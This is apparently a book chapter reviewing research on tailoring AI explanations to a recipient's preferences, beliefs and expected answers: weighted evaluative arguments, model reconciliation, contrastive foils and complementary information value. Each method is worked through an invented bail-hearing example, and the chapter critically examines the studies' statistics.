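The film-review method treats each word as either relevant or not, but priorities are a matter of degree. Carenini and Moore, in *A Strategy for Generating Evaluative Arguments*, deal with degrees by giving each consideration a weight. Their system argues for or against a house on behalf of a buyer, and it values a house e as

v(e) = Σ wᵢ × vᵢ(xᵢ).

Here xᵢ is a fact about the house, such as its distance from a park. The function vᵢ turns that fact into a score from 0 (worst for this buyer) to 1 (best). The weight wᵢ is how much the buyer cares about that fact, and the weights add up to 1. Considerations can contain smaller ones. If location has a weight of 0.5 and the park accounts for 0.2 of location, the park's weight is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

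The system then calculates how strong a reason each consideration provides:

strength = w × max(v, 1 − v).

A reason is strong if the buyer cares about it and the house does very well or very badly on it. The system mentions a reason only if its strength is more than k standard deviations above the average. The designer chooses k, and a higher k gives a shorter argument.

*An Empirical Study of the Influence of User Tailoring* (Carenini and Moore, 2001) shows two arguments for the same house. One was for a buyer who cared more than twice as much about location as about quality. It began with the location, mentioned the nearby shops and described the quality as good. The other was for a buyer who loved Victorian houses. It began with the quality, which it described as excellent, and mentioned the Victorian style, but also that the park was somewhat far away. Both arguments mentioned the heavy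 traffic as a drawback.

We can apply the same formulas to the man charged with burglary. In this invented example, v is how well release serves each consideration.

| Consideration | v | Cautious judge's weight | Strength | Circumstance-minded judge's weight | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing a new offence | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| Getting him back to court | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
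| Letting him keep his job and home | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

If k is 0, the system mentions only reasons of above-average strength. For the cautious judge, the average is about 0.25, and the system mentions only a new offence. For the circumstance-minded judge, it is about 0.30, and the system mentions only the job and home. The circumstance-minded judge is therefore not told the main reason against release. This does no harm if the judge already knows it, but the weights don't show what the judge knows. Carenini and Moore keep a separate record of which facts the reader knows, but use it only to order the reasons.

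The total value of release is 0.82 for the circumstance-minded judge and 0.42 for the cautious judge. Anything below 0.5 counts as negative, so the system would give the cautious judge an argument against release. Carenini and Moore call their arguments "honest and balanced" because they support the verdict that the reader's own preferences imply. This makes sense for house buyers, whose preferences determine which house is best for them. A bail system that recommends release to every judge could not follow this rule. Carenini and Moore note that a system would have to exaggerate the supporting evidence and mention only weak counterarguments, or none, to argue for a higher value than the reader's preferences support. An honest system would have to tell the cautious judge that, by the judge's own weights, the reasons against release are stronger.

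Even the balanced strategy uses persuasive techniques. Following textbooks on argument, it puts the strongest supporting reason first, the second strongest last, and strong counterarguments in the middle, where they have the least effect. A judge needs to notice strong counterarguments, so a system used in court should not copy this order.

The formula also suits bail decisions less well than house-buying. Adding up weighted scores works if the outcomes are certain and the considerations do not affect one another's value. Carenini and Moore chose the facts about their houses with these conditions in mind. In a bail case, nobody knows whether the man will offend, and a judge may care less about whether he keeps his job if he is likely to hurt someone.

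### Liking a house and valuing it correctly

To test tailoring, Carenini and Moore used a questionnaire to estimate how much weight each of 30 people gave to different features of a house. Each person then chose their four favourite houses from a collection. The system invented a new house to suit that person and presented it with a tailored argument, an argument for someone who cares equally about everything, or no argument. All three groups could see the full details of the new house.

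The researchers measured how much people liked the new house compared with the houses on their final list of favourites, in standard deviations. The average was 0.88 with a tailored argument, 0.33 with an untailored one and 0.25 with none. The tailored argument did significantly better than both alternatives (p = .04 and p = .03), but each group had only ten people. The groups did not differ significantly on other measures, such as whether people added the new house to their list. In *Generating and evaluating evaluative arguments*, Carenini and Moore (2006) later called the benefit of tailoring "only marginally confirmed", though they added that other researchers' tests had since supported it.

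In *Evaluating User-Tailored Evaluative Arguments*, Carenini argues that an advertisement should try to increase liking, whereas an adviser should bring a person's liking to the level that their own preferences imply. Carenini therefore compared how much people liked the new house with how much their weights predicted they should. This analysis included a fourth group of ten, who had read a longer tailored argument.

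People who read the short tailored argument liked the house 0.24 standard deviations more than their weights predicted. The others liked it less than predicted, by 0.22 with the untailored argument, 0.26 with no argument and 0.49 with the long tailored one. None of these differences was significant at the 5 per cent level. Taken at face value, the short tailored argument left people about as far above their predicted liking as those with no argument were below it. Tailoring therefore seemed to persuade people, but there is no sign in the same data that it worked as advice.

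People also spent less time looking at other houses after a tailored argument, about 2 minutes 44 seconds compared with 3 minutes 56 seconds without an argument. This may save a buyer time, but a judge who stopped reading the file sooner could miss something the explanation left out.

### Sharing a person's reasons but not their decision

People who prefer a tailored explanation may like its reasons or merely its conclusion. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. They gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas in which two values conflicted. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma, and participants chose which one they would want to ask about a similar decision of their own.

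In one dilemma, a person must choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a work presentation. For someone who values friendship above achievement, the fully matched adviser recommended the party because going shows care for the friend. The decision-matched adviser also recommended it, but because going would strengthen the person's reputation. The reason-matched adviser recommended staying at home because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself.

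Participants chose the reason-matched adviser 40 per cent of the time, a statistically significant lead over both the fully matched one (31 per cent) and the decision-matched one (29 per cent). Park and colleagues suggest that people may value a view that differs from their own if it is based on something they care about. For the cautious judge, this would be a case for release based on public safety.

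A simpler explanation also fits the numbers: people may have chosen an adviser who agreed with them. Only the reason-matched adviser recommended the option that the person's values seemed to oppose, and the other two shared the remaining 60 per cent of choices. The researchers inferred which option each person favoured from the questionnaire and did not ask what the person would do. If people would really have taken the option their values seemed to oppose 40 per cent of the time, choosing by agreement alone would have produced a split of about 40, 30 and 30 per cent. A fourth adviser, with the opposite recommendation and the other value's reasons, would have helped to distinguish these explanations. The researchers had written such replies but did not use them for an adviser.

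The fully matched and decision-matched advisers made the same recommendation, and participants chose the first hardly more often than the second (p = .54). This doesn't support the idea that people want their own reasons, but participants may not have noticed much difference. Other readers who compared pairs of replies recommending the same option rated the difference between the reasons at 3 out of 5 on average.

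Participants then considered the same advisers for new tasks, such as making an apology or screening job applicants, without seeing what the advisers would say. Preference for the reason-matched adviser fell by 12.9 percentage points relative to the fully matched one, and no adviser was reliably ahead. For decisions that affect others, which are the closest to a judge's, 34 per cent of choices went to the fully matched adviser, 30 per cent to the decision-matched one and 36 per cent to the reason-matched one.

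They could also refuse all three advisers, and did so in 12 per cent of choices about whom to consult, 27 per cent about who should draft a message and 38 per cent about who should act on their behalf. People with stronger values were more likely to refuse an adviser for consulting or drafting. The drop in preference may have come from the new tasks or from not seeing the advice, as well as from the advisers' larger role. All the choices were hypothetical, and the study did not measure whether any adviser improved a decision.

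Its materials also show how easily a system can fit reasons to a person. For every dilemma, a language model used each of two values to argue for both options. Readers identified the value behind 88 per cent of the arguments that used a value to support the less obvious option. A bail system could similarly use public safety to argue for either release or detention, even if its reasons were inaccurate, so a judge who hears a reason they care about has learned nothing yet about whether the recommendation is right.

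## Explaining where the recipient's expectation differs from the AI's answer

A system can also choose which reasons to give based on the answer the judge expected. If the judge expected detention and the system recommends supervised release, they may have different information or weigh the outcomes differently. When the information differs, one missing or mistaken fact may account for the whole disagreement, and the system can explain its answer by supplying or correcting that fact alone.

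Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions for robots and other agents, have turned this idea into a formal method. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) objected that earlier systems explained a plan only in terms of their own model of the problem, a practice the researchers call a soliloquy. In model reconciliation, the system compares its model with the person's and corrects the differences that make its plan look wrong.

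Their example is a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before it moves, or it may topple over. Someone who doesn't know this sees the robot tuck in its arm before carrying a block across the room and thinks the step is pointless. The person needs to learn only that the robot can't move until its arm is tucked in.

### The smallest set of corrections

Chakraborti and colleagues write each picture of the problem as a set of statements about the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires, does and costs. Let A be the AI's set and J the AI's estimate of the judge's set. A correction either adds a statement from A to J or removes a statement from J that is not in A. If E is a set of corrections, J + E is the judge's picture after the explanation. E is a complete explanation of the AI's answer, a*, if

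Cost(a*, J + E) = the lowest Cost(a, J + E) of any available answer a.

An explanation is complete if no answer looks better than the AI's answer, a*, to someone with the corrected picture. A minimal explanation is a complete one with the fewest corrections. To find it, an algorithm starts from the recipient's uncorrected picture, J, and tries small sets of corrections before larger ones until a* comes out best.

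Suppose a system recommends supervised release for a man charged with burglary. The judge is cautious and, as in the bar-fight case, counts harm after release as a loss of 10 and needless detention as a loss of 2. The man's risk of causing harm is 30 per cent if he is released without supervision, so the expected loss is 3.0 for unsupervised release and 1.4 for detention. Supervision would cut the risk to 10 per cent and the expected loss to 1.0, which makes supervised release the best option. But the judge plans to detain him because the judge believes the supervision programme excludes people charged with burglary.

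In fact, the programme has accepted them since March. The judge's picture differs from the system's in three other ways. The judge doesn't know that there is a two-week wait for a place or that a court officer supervises people while they wait, and wrongly thinks the sheriff runs the programme. If nobody supervised the man during the wait, his risk would be 25 per cent. The table shows what the judge would do after various explanations.

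| What the system tells the judge | Expected loss from supervised release, as the judge sees it | Judge's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Option not available | Detention |
| Who runs the programme | Option not available | Detention |
| Burglary is not excluded | 1.0 | Supervised release |
| Burglary is not excluded; there is a two-week wait | 2.5 | Detention |
| Burglary is not excluded; an officer supervises people who are waiting | 1.0 | Supervised release |
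| All four corrections | 1.0 | Supervised release |

The minimal explanation is that the programme does not exclude burglary, but if a clerk then mentions the two-week wait, the judge will go back to favouring detention. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if it still works whatever other differences the person later learns about. The smallest monotonic explanation here has two corrections, one about burglary and one about the officer. This one suits a court better because the lawyers may raise anything the system left out.

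In tests on two standard planning problems with ten differences between the pictures, minimal explanations contained one to three corrections and monotonic ones at most five. A third problem, about deliveries, had only five differences, and the explanations contained four or five corrections, so the saving depends on the problem. The search can also be slow. For one problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. However, comparing a few bail options is far easier than comparing whole plans.

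Several explanations may be equally short. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that people value some corrections more than others that are equivalent in theory. A system could break such ties by choosing the correction that relates to the judge's priorities.

Some evidence suggests that people explain things to one another this way. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (Kambhampati, 2019) reports that participants in an experiment exchanged explanations of the kind the algorithm computes, and needed fewer of them when the behaviour matched what they expected.

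The method assumes that people draw every conclusion that follows from what they believe. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't true, but say the explanations have still proved useful in many settings. If a judge knows that the programme accepts burglary cases but has not thought of using it, the judge has no false belief to correct, so the algorithm produces no explanation.

### When the system is unsure what the judge believes

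Chakraborti and colleagues also assume that the system already has a model of how the person understands the problem. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls this assumption unrealistic for robots that help people at home, because nobody wants to spell out everything they believe. It uses dialogue to look for differences between the person's understanding and the robot's.

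Another approach is for the AI to consider several possibilities for what the recipient might believe. Suppose the judge believes either that the programme excludes burglary or that it has shut down. A "conformant" explanation works in both cases, for example by stating that the programme is open and accepts people charged with burglary. A "conditional" explanation can be shorter because the AI first asks the judge a question and then tailors the explanation to the answer. With only two possibilities, reading an extra half-sentence is probably less trouble for the judge than answering a question.

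Vasileiou and Yeoh point out in *PLEASE* that if a system records only what it is sure the judge knows, it will record almost nothing and explain far too much. If it guesses generously instead, its explanation may depend on things the judge has never heard of. They suggest that the system should also find out which terms the judge knows. This requires less than knowing what the judge believes, since a judge can know the term "supervised release" without knowing who qualifies for it.

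Their system removes unfamiliar terms with a logical operation called forgetting, which combines the statements that contain the term. Suppose the system's reasons are "burglary is a Tier 2 offence" and "the programme accepts people charged with Tier 2 offences", and the judge has never heard of the tiers. Forgetting "Tier 2" leaves "the programme accepts people charged with burglary". Any conclusion that does not mention the tiers still follows.

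If the system removes too many terms, the explanation only restates its conclusion that supervised release is available. Vasileiou and Yeoh therefore remove only enough terms to bring the explanation under a length limit. The shorter version may still omit what a lawyer would need to check the claim, in this case the tier, so a court should keep the full version on file.

*Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) rejects estimating what the recipient understands, on the grounds that nobody can verify the estimate. Its system instead combines reports about a task into one account of the current situation and records where each item came from. A court could similarly show every judge a list of the available options, with the rules for each. Such a list would have corrected the judge's mistake about burglary without anyone having to guess what the mistake was. This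 seems the better approach when the relevant facts fit on half a page, but with a long case file the system must still choose which facts to show.

### Predicting the answer a person would give

A system can predict what someone will decide without knowing why. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, use such a prediction as the foil. They tested this by asking people to choose the best of seven exercises for a fictional character. One character, Natalie, is a 62-year-old retiree who wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and who likes indoor and group activities.

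Their system has four parts. The task model gives each exercise y a score for a character x:

score(y) = Σ wᵢ × gᵢ(x, y).

Here gᵢ measures how well the exercise suits the character on one criterion, such as intensity or a particular goal, and wᵢ is the weight of that criterion. The researchers learned the weights from an expert's rankings. The human model uses the same formula, but with weights learned from laypeople's choices. The AI's answer is normally the exercise that scores highest under the expert's weights. The foil is the exercise, other than the AI's answer, that scores highest under the laypeople's weights. For Natalie, the AI recommends pilates and the foil is resistance training.

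The third part compares the two exercises in each respect, using the expert's weights:

Δᵢ = wᵢ × (gᵢ(x, answer) − gᵢ(x, foil)).

A positive Δᵢ favours the AI's answer, and a negative one favours the foil. If Δᵢ is zero, the explanation omits that respect. The language model GPT-4 then puts the differences into words, for example that resistance training may build more muscle but pilates does more for flexibility. The usual one-sided explanation also includes the fact that pilates is an indoor activity, which doesn't help someone who was thinking of another indoor activity.

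In the experiment, 628 people chose exercises for five characters on their own, then for 14 with one of five kinds of help, then for five more on their own. The AI was right about 10 of the 14. The percentages in the "afterwards" column are adjusted for how well people did at the start.

| Kind of help | Correct afterwards, without help | Correct during the 14 tasks | Chose the AI's answer when it was wrong |
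|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | 31% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own first answer | 43% | 57% | 59% |
| Contrast with the predicted answer | 47% | 56% | 58% |

People who saw contrasts with the predicted answer scored eight percentage points higher afterwards than those who saw one-sided explanations (p = .02), a difference of 0.4 of a question out of five. The researchers measured this immediately, so the skill may not last. During the 14 tasks, the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly, though the data don't rule out a small loss.

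The evidence that the choice of foil mattered is weaker. The predicted foil beat the random one by six points, a difference that was only marginally significant (p = .09). Buçinca and colleagues may be right to suggest that a random exercise was often a reasonable choice too, and that a random medical treatment would make a much worse foil, but this experiment can't show it.

The human model also predicted the choice of an average person. The researchers trained it on 100 choices by 20 people, and it correctly predicted which of two exercises a person would prefer 69 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. Everyone in the group saw the same foil for a given character, and the screen introduced it as what "many people" would choose. As in Lai and colleagues' second experiment, the benefit came from an explanation that suited people in general. Buçinca and colleagues expect a model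 of each individual to work better and suggest training it on that person's past decisions. For a judge, the decision trees fitted to past rulings could supply the foil.

Asking people for their own answer first gives the system the exact foil, but people who were asked did not learn significantly more than those whose foils the system predicted. The people who were asked also felt less competent and less free in their choices, perhaps because the AI criticised their answers. This is a reason to predict a judge's answer when the prediction is likely to be right, and to ask for it only when it isn't.

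The researchers expect their method to help most when the decision-maker has several options. If a judge can only release or detain, the foil (the option the judge expected instead of the AI's answer) is obvious. But if the options include an electronic tag, supervised release and cash bail, a system that guesses which one the judge has in mind can leave out much of what it would otherwise have to explain.

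A system can correctly identify the foil, the answer the judge expected, without knowing why the judge expected it. In the supervised-release case, a human model might correctly predict that the judge expects detention. The comparison could then show that supervised release would let the man keep his job, which the judge never doubted, without explaining who qualifies. Model reconciliation would find the judge's mistake, but only if the system had an estimate of the judge's beliefs. A system could use the two methods together. If the beliefs it attributes to the judge imply supervised release but the judge's past rulings suggest detention, its estimate of the judge's beliefs or priorities probably contains an error.

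### Explanations that make a prediction less surprising

An explanation can also address surprise without a model of the individual recipient. In *Generating Simple, Conservative and Unifying Explanations for Logistic Regression Models*, Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2024) call an explanation "conservative" if it makes a prediction less surprising given what people already know. They take the term from the philosophy of science, and it does not refer to politics or to a judge's caution, so either of our two judges could receive a conservative explanation.

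Their example is a model that labels cars acceptable or unacceptable by adding up scores for each feature. A total above zero means "acceptable". Every car starts at −1.67, and one car's high price (−0.45) and high maintenance costs (−0.29) bring it down to −2.41. Its four seats (+1.48) and medium safety rating (+0.94) add 2.42, just enough to bring the total above zero. A simple explanation is therefore that the car is acceptable mainly because of its seats and safety rating. This leaves out its large boot and four doors.

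A conservative explanation also includes the drawback that weighs most heavily against the prediction, here the high price, and any other drawback with at least 75 per cent of that weight. The maintenance costs weigh less than that, so the explanation omits them. It then gives the fewest changes that would reverse the prediction. In this case, the car would be unacceptable if it had two seats instead of four.

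For the man in the first burglary example, whose predicted risk was 18 per cent, a conservative explanation might be that, although he has an earlier arrest, the system recommends release mainly because he has never missed a court date and is 44. It might add that two missed dates would have changed the recommendation.

Maruf and colleagues showed 40 people explanations for four cars. On a seven-point scale, people liked the conservative explanations more than the simple ones (5.21 against 3.40), and also rated them as more complete and more helpful for understanding the AI. But another kind of explanation, which added only how many similar cars out of 100 received the same label, did just as well (5.18). People may have valued the extra information rather than the attention to what was surprising.

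Participants also guessed each label before seeing it, and in 16 per cent of responses the guess differed from the AI's prediction. Conservative explanations should be most useful in these cases. Participants liked them more than the simple ones (4.96 against 3.04) but did not rate them significantly higher on anything else, including how well they helped people understand the AI. With so few cases, the study could easily have missed a real difference. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found contrastive explanations especially valuable when people disagreed with the AI. Maruf and colleagues suggest that this may be because those explanations stated the expectation they addressed. The 2024 explanations did not take people's guesses into account and addressed only the features that counted against the prediction.

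People were also less satisfied when a conservative explanation left out a feature they expected, even if that feature had hardly affected the prediction. When the price was missing, at least three-quarters of them said they had expected it. A judge may similarly look for the charge, and the system could include a short note that it made little difference. The study measured opinions of explanations, so it doesn't show whether any of them would lead to better decisions.

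### Wrong foils, different values and mistaken systems

An explanation that addresses the wrong foil is wasted, as Willie Sutton's was on the priest who questioned him. The wrong foil may also suggest an option the judge hadn't considered. Telling someone that many people would choose resistance training does little harm, but telling a judge that most colleagues would detain this man pressures the judge to do the same.

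A disagreement about values is harder to handle because the sets of statements in model reconciliation include goals and costs. An algorithm that is allowed to correct any of these statements can "correct" how bad the judge considers needless detention, just as it corrects a mistake about who qualifies for supervision. Correcting a person's beliefs about the goal makes sense for the robot, since the person has to know its goal to understand its plan. A bail system may tell the judge which priorities its designers assumed, but it should not treat the judge's own priorities as errors.

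If the system is allowed to correct only factual errors, it will sometimes find no complete explanation, as with the cautious judge who accepts the 18 per cent figure and still detains the man. The system should then report that the remaining disagreement is probably about how much risk to accept.

The judge can still learn how the system reached its recommendation. *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) presents a dialogue designed for this purpose. The person asks about a decision, the system gives an argument, and each side can challenge the other. The dialogue ends when the person says they understand, whether or not they agree.

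The worst case is when the judge is right and the system is wrong, because every correction, by definition, brings the judge's beliefs closer to the system's information. Suppose the programme stopped accepting burglary cases last week, and the judge has heard about the change but the system's records are out of date. The algorithm will produce the same short explanation as before, which is now false. It can't detect the error because the explanation still matches the system's information.

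The exercise experiment suggests that contrastive explanations do little to protect people from wrong AI advice. When the AI was wrong, people with AI help chose the right exercise 14 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for people without it. Contrastive explanations did not reduce over-reliance compared with one-sided ones. Even people who answered before seeing the AI's advice ended up with its wrong answer 59 per cent of the time, although earlier studies had found that deciding first makes people less likely to follow bad advice. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that an explanation is more persuasive when it addresses a person's own answer.

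These figures should be read with caution because the AI's wrong answers were the ones to which the human model assigned the highest probability, so some participants would have chosen them anyway. The predicted foil was also wrong in these cases, so people who saw it were comparing two wrong answers. The experiment therefore can't show whether a correct foil would have helped people catch the AI's mistake. The researchers recommend giving contrastive explanations only when the AI is highly confident, but a system with out-of-date records may be highly confident and still wrong.

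So the judge also has to give information to the system. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that a person and a robot correct each other, since neither is likely to start with a complete picture. An experiment planned in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) would measure how accurate each side's picture becomes separately from how closely the two agree. If a judge gives up a true belief because of the system's explanation, agreement increases but accuracy falls. But both sides in the experiment would start with correct, incomplete information, so neither would have a false belief to pass on.

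In court, the system could give the source and date of any fact that contradicts what the judge seems to believe. "Under its rules of 3 March, the programme accepts burglary cases" is only a few words longer than the claim alone, and a judge who knows the rules changed last week can see at once that the system is using the old ones.

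## Measuring which information the recipient has not used

Model reconciliation needs an estimate of what the judge believes. Nobody can observe that directly, but court records show what the judge decided. Guo, Hartline and colleagues argue in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) that any information a person uses should eventually show up in their decisions. For example, a judge who considers how earlier arrests ended will tend to detain fewer of the defendants whose arrests did not lead to a conviction. If the outcomes of those arrests still help to predict harm once we know the judge's decision, the judge has not used all the information in them.

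*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a measure of complementary information, meaning information that would improve a decision and that the person's judgement does not already reflect.

### The value of one more fact

The measure relies on an imaginary ideal decision-maker who knows how often each outcome follows each combination of facts. Let y be the outcome that matters, in this case whether the defendant would do harm if released, and let S(d, y) be the payoff from decision d when the outcome is y. V is a piece of information, called a signal, and v is its value in a particular case. The best average payoff that anyone could get from V is

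R(V) = Σ P(v) × max over d of [Σ P(y | v) × S(d, y)].

The inner sum covers the possible outcomes and gives the expected payoff of a decision. The ideal decision-maker picks the decision with the highest one, and the outer sum averages over the values of V. If D stands for the decisions the judge made without the AI's help, the complementary value of V is

R(D and V together) − R(D).

In this invented example, each of 100 defendants has one earlier arrest, and V is whether that arrest led to a charge. The losses are those of the cautious judge in the bar-fight case, 10 for harm after release and 2 for needless detention. For now, we assume we know what every defendant would have done if released.

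| Judge's decision | Earlier arrest | Defendants | Would do harm | Loss if all released | Loss if all detained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | No charge | 40 | 2 | 20 | 76 |
| Release | Charge | 20 | 3 | 30 | 34 |
| Detain | No charge | 20 | 2 | 20 | 36 |
| Detain | Charge | 20 | 8 | 80 | 24 |

An ideal decision-maker who sees only the judge's decisions cannot do better than to follow them. The total loss is then 20 + 30 + 36 + 24 = 110, so R(D) is −1.10 per case. Someone who also knows how each arrest ended would release the third group, which reduces the loss to 94. The complementary value of knowing how the arrest ended is therefore 0.16 per case.

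The fact would be worth more to someone who knew nothing else. Without any information, the best policy is to release everyone, at a loss of 150. The fact alone reduces this to 98, a gain of 0.52 per case, so the judge's decisions already reflect most of its value. Adding the judge's decisions reduces the loss further, to 94, which suggests that the judge also uses information other than how the arrest ended.

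R(D) measures how much the decisions reveal, not how good they are. A judge who made the opposite decision in all 100 cases would have the same R(D), because the ideal decision-maker would reverse them. Yes-or-no decisions also hide changes in the judge's risk estimate that are too small to change the decision. If the absence of a charge lowered the estimate from 40 to 25 per cent, the cautious judge would still detain the man, and the measure would treat the fact as unused. The judge's own risk estimates would make a better D.

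### Estimating the value from past cases

Counting cases in a table works only when the same facts recur, and no two X-rays or full case files are alike. So Guo and colleagues train two predictive models on past cases. One predicts the outcome from the person's decision and the signal, and the other from the decision alone. For each case, an algorithm finds the best decision according to each model, scores both decisions against the actual outcome, and subtracts the payoff without the signal from the payoff with it. The average difference is the signal's estimated complementary value.

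The models need testing on cases they were not trained on. Their probabilities must also be calibrated, so that, for example, harm follows in about 20 per cent of the cases given a 20 per cent risk. Guo and colleagues prove that the value the algorithm misses through poor calibration is at most twice the average calibration error, multiplied by the range of the payoff. This limit can be loose. On one X-ray task with payoffs from 0 to 1, estimates of the same information's value from three learning methods were 0.076, 0.086 and 0.108, while the limits on what they could have missed were between 0.05 and 0.08.

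Explaining a single case requires knowing whether the signal's value in that case matters. A second measure therefore averages only over cases that share that value. In the table, 60 defendants had an arrest without a charge. Knowing this reduces the total loss for these cases from 56 to 40, or by 0.27 per case. For the other 40 defendants, knowing about the charge changes no decision, so it has a value of zero. The measure can also be negative if the information is false. An ideal decision-maker who wrongly believed that none of those 40 had faced a charge would release them all, increasing the loss by 1.40 per case.

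Even this version is an average over all 60 defendants. The gain of 0.27 comes entirely from the 20 the judge would detain, for whom the fact is worth 0.80 each. The judge would release the other 40 anyway. A system that knows the judge's provisional decision can therefore choose what to show more precisely than one that relies on the measure alone.

### How ILIV-SHAP differs from SHAP

Guo and colleagues use the single-case measure to build an explanation called ILIV-SHAP (ILIV stands for instance-level agent-complementary information value). SHAP adds the inputs one at a time and scores how far each one moves the prediction. At each step, ILIV-SHAP instead measures how much the prediction from the inputs added so far would help an ideal decision-maker who already has the person's decisions. An input's score is the average increase in this help when it is added, and the scores add up to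 the complementary value of the full prediction.

In the burglary case, SHAP ranks the man's age well above his job. If judges' decisions already reflect age but not employment, ILIV-SHAP could rank the job first.

ILIV-SHAP can only score inputs that the model uses. If the model never had the information that the man lives with his sister, that information gets no score, however much the judge needs it. The score also measures how useful an input is but not whether it raises or lowers the risk, so a recipient needs the ordinary SHAP values too. Guo and colleagues accept that their method shares SHAP's known theoretical problems.

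### A test with house prices

To test the explanation, Guo and colleagues recruited 421 people in the United States to each guess the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, from six features. People then revised their guesses after seeing an AI's predictions. The researchers disguised two of the features, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" with altered scales, so people could make little use of them.

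Half of the conditions used an AI trained on all six features, and the others used an AI trained on only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the first AI's data so that both would be about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3 and 14.5 per cent. But they estimated that the first had more complementary value to people, at 4.6 percentage points of error against 2.0 for the second. Participants saw no explanation, a table of SHAP values, or the same table with highlights on the features that had high ILIV-SHAP scores. The results below show by how many percentage points the AI reduced people's average error.

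| | No explanation | SHAP | SHAP with ILIV-SHAP highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with all six features | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| AI with the four clear features | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

With the six-feature AI, the highlights improved on both SHAP alone (p = .002) and no explanation (p = .010). These tests count each of a person's 12 guesses as a separate observation, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

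The other comparisons are less favourable. Across all three kinds of explanation, the two AIs did not differ significantly (p = .555), and without highlights the four-feature AI did slightly better. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that complementary value alone predicts which AI will help people more. With the four-feature AI, people who saw highlights improved less than the others, perhaps because the highlights drew attention to features they had already considered.

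Guo and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept because they created the information gap themselves. They also calculated the ILIV-SHAP scores from other people's earlier guesses, so the highlights fitted an average participant. Participants could not find out what "Feature X" meant, so at most they could learn from the highlights when the AI had information they lacked. A judge who hears that an arrest ended without a charge, by contrast, can reason about that information.

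The researchers also examined four tasks from an older dataset, in which 1,088 people made judgements before and after AI advice. They conclude that complementary value predicts improvement. People did improve most on the two tasks with the highest values, but of the other two, they improved more on the one with the lower value. On the task where they improved most, they achieved only about a third of the possible gain.

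### X-rays, deepfakes and written evidence

In a demonstration with chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues compared five image models with radiologists' written reports, using blood tests to indicate which patients probably had heart problems. Every model contained information that the reports did not reflect, worth at least 20 per cent of the total available value, and the reports also added information to every model. This supports using the two together, but it doesn't show that the radiologists overlooked anything. They wrote the reports to describe what they saw rather than to predict blood test results, and a labelling program then reduced each report to a list of findings.

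The deepfake demonstration used judgements by 5,524 people on whether videos were genuine. The AI's predictions captured about 65 per cent of the available value, people's own judgements about 15 per cent, and their judgements after seeing the AI's predictions only about 30 per cent. The AI made much better use of one helpful clue, a flickering face, than people did, and seeing the AI's prediction barely changed this. The 2024 paper therefore suggests that explanations should point to signals that the AI has used well and the person has not.

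Much of the evidence in a court case is text, which has no ready-made list of inputs to score. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to extract such signals from text, rewarding it for naming signals that were in the text and improved on an existing recommendation. They then had 232 people judge whether conversations with chatbots were toxic. Everyone saw a recommendation based on one demographic group's ratings, and the correct answer was the majority view of all raters. People were right 49.8 per cent of the time with the recommendation alone and 60.9 per cent when they also saw the extracted signals.

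A direct prediction from another model contained more information than the cues, but people who saw it were right only 48.2 per cent of the time. This is a good reason to name the missing evidence rather than just supply a better estimate. However, the cues filled gaps in the recommendation, not in each participant's own judgement. The method also discards rare signals because it can't estimate their value reliably. In bail cases, this could remove an unusual but decisive fact, such as a threat against a witness.

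### Checking whether an explanation could help

The same arithmetic can show whether an explanation is worth testing. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo et al.) proposes two checks before the experiment. The first compares R(X), the best payoff from everything in the file, with the best payoff from no information. If the difference is small, nobody could gain much by studying individual cases more carefully. The second compares R(X) with R(D). If that difference is small, people's decisions already reflect nearly everything useful in the file. Researchers run the experiment only after these checks, giving the explanation to some people and not to others and comparing how well they decide.

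People may also know things that are not in the file, such as what a judge heard in court. The researchers check for this by adding people's decisions to the file and seeing whether the ideal decision-maker does better. If it does, the decisions contain traces of this private information, so the upper limit should be R(X and D together).

Guo and colleagues applied the checks to two published experiments. In one, people had to spot deceptive hotel reviews, and their unaided decisions reflected only about a fifth of the available value. Highlighting influential words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. But highlighting random words raised it by 7, so much of the benefit may not have depended on which words were highlighted. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost no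 complementary information, and accuracy changed by only −2 to +1 points, as the checks would have predicted.

### What the person already knows

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, start from what the person knows rather than what they decide. If H is the person's information, A is the AI's, and v is the most that information can improve a decision, then the AI's marginal value is

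v(A | H) = v(A and H together) − v(H).

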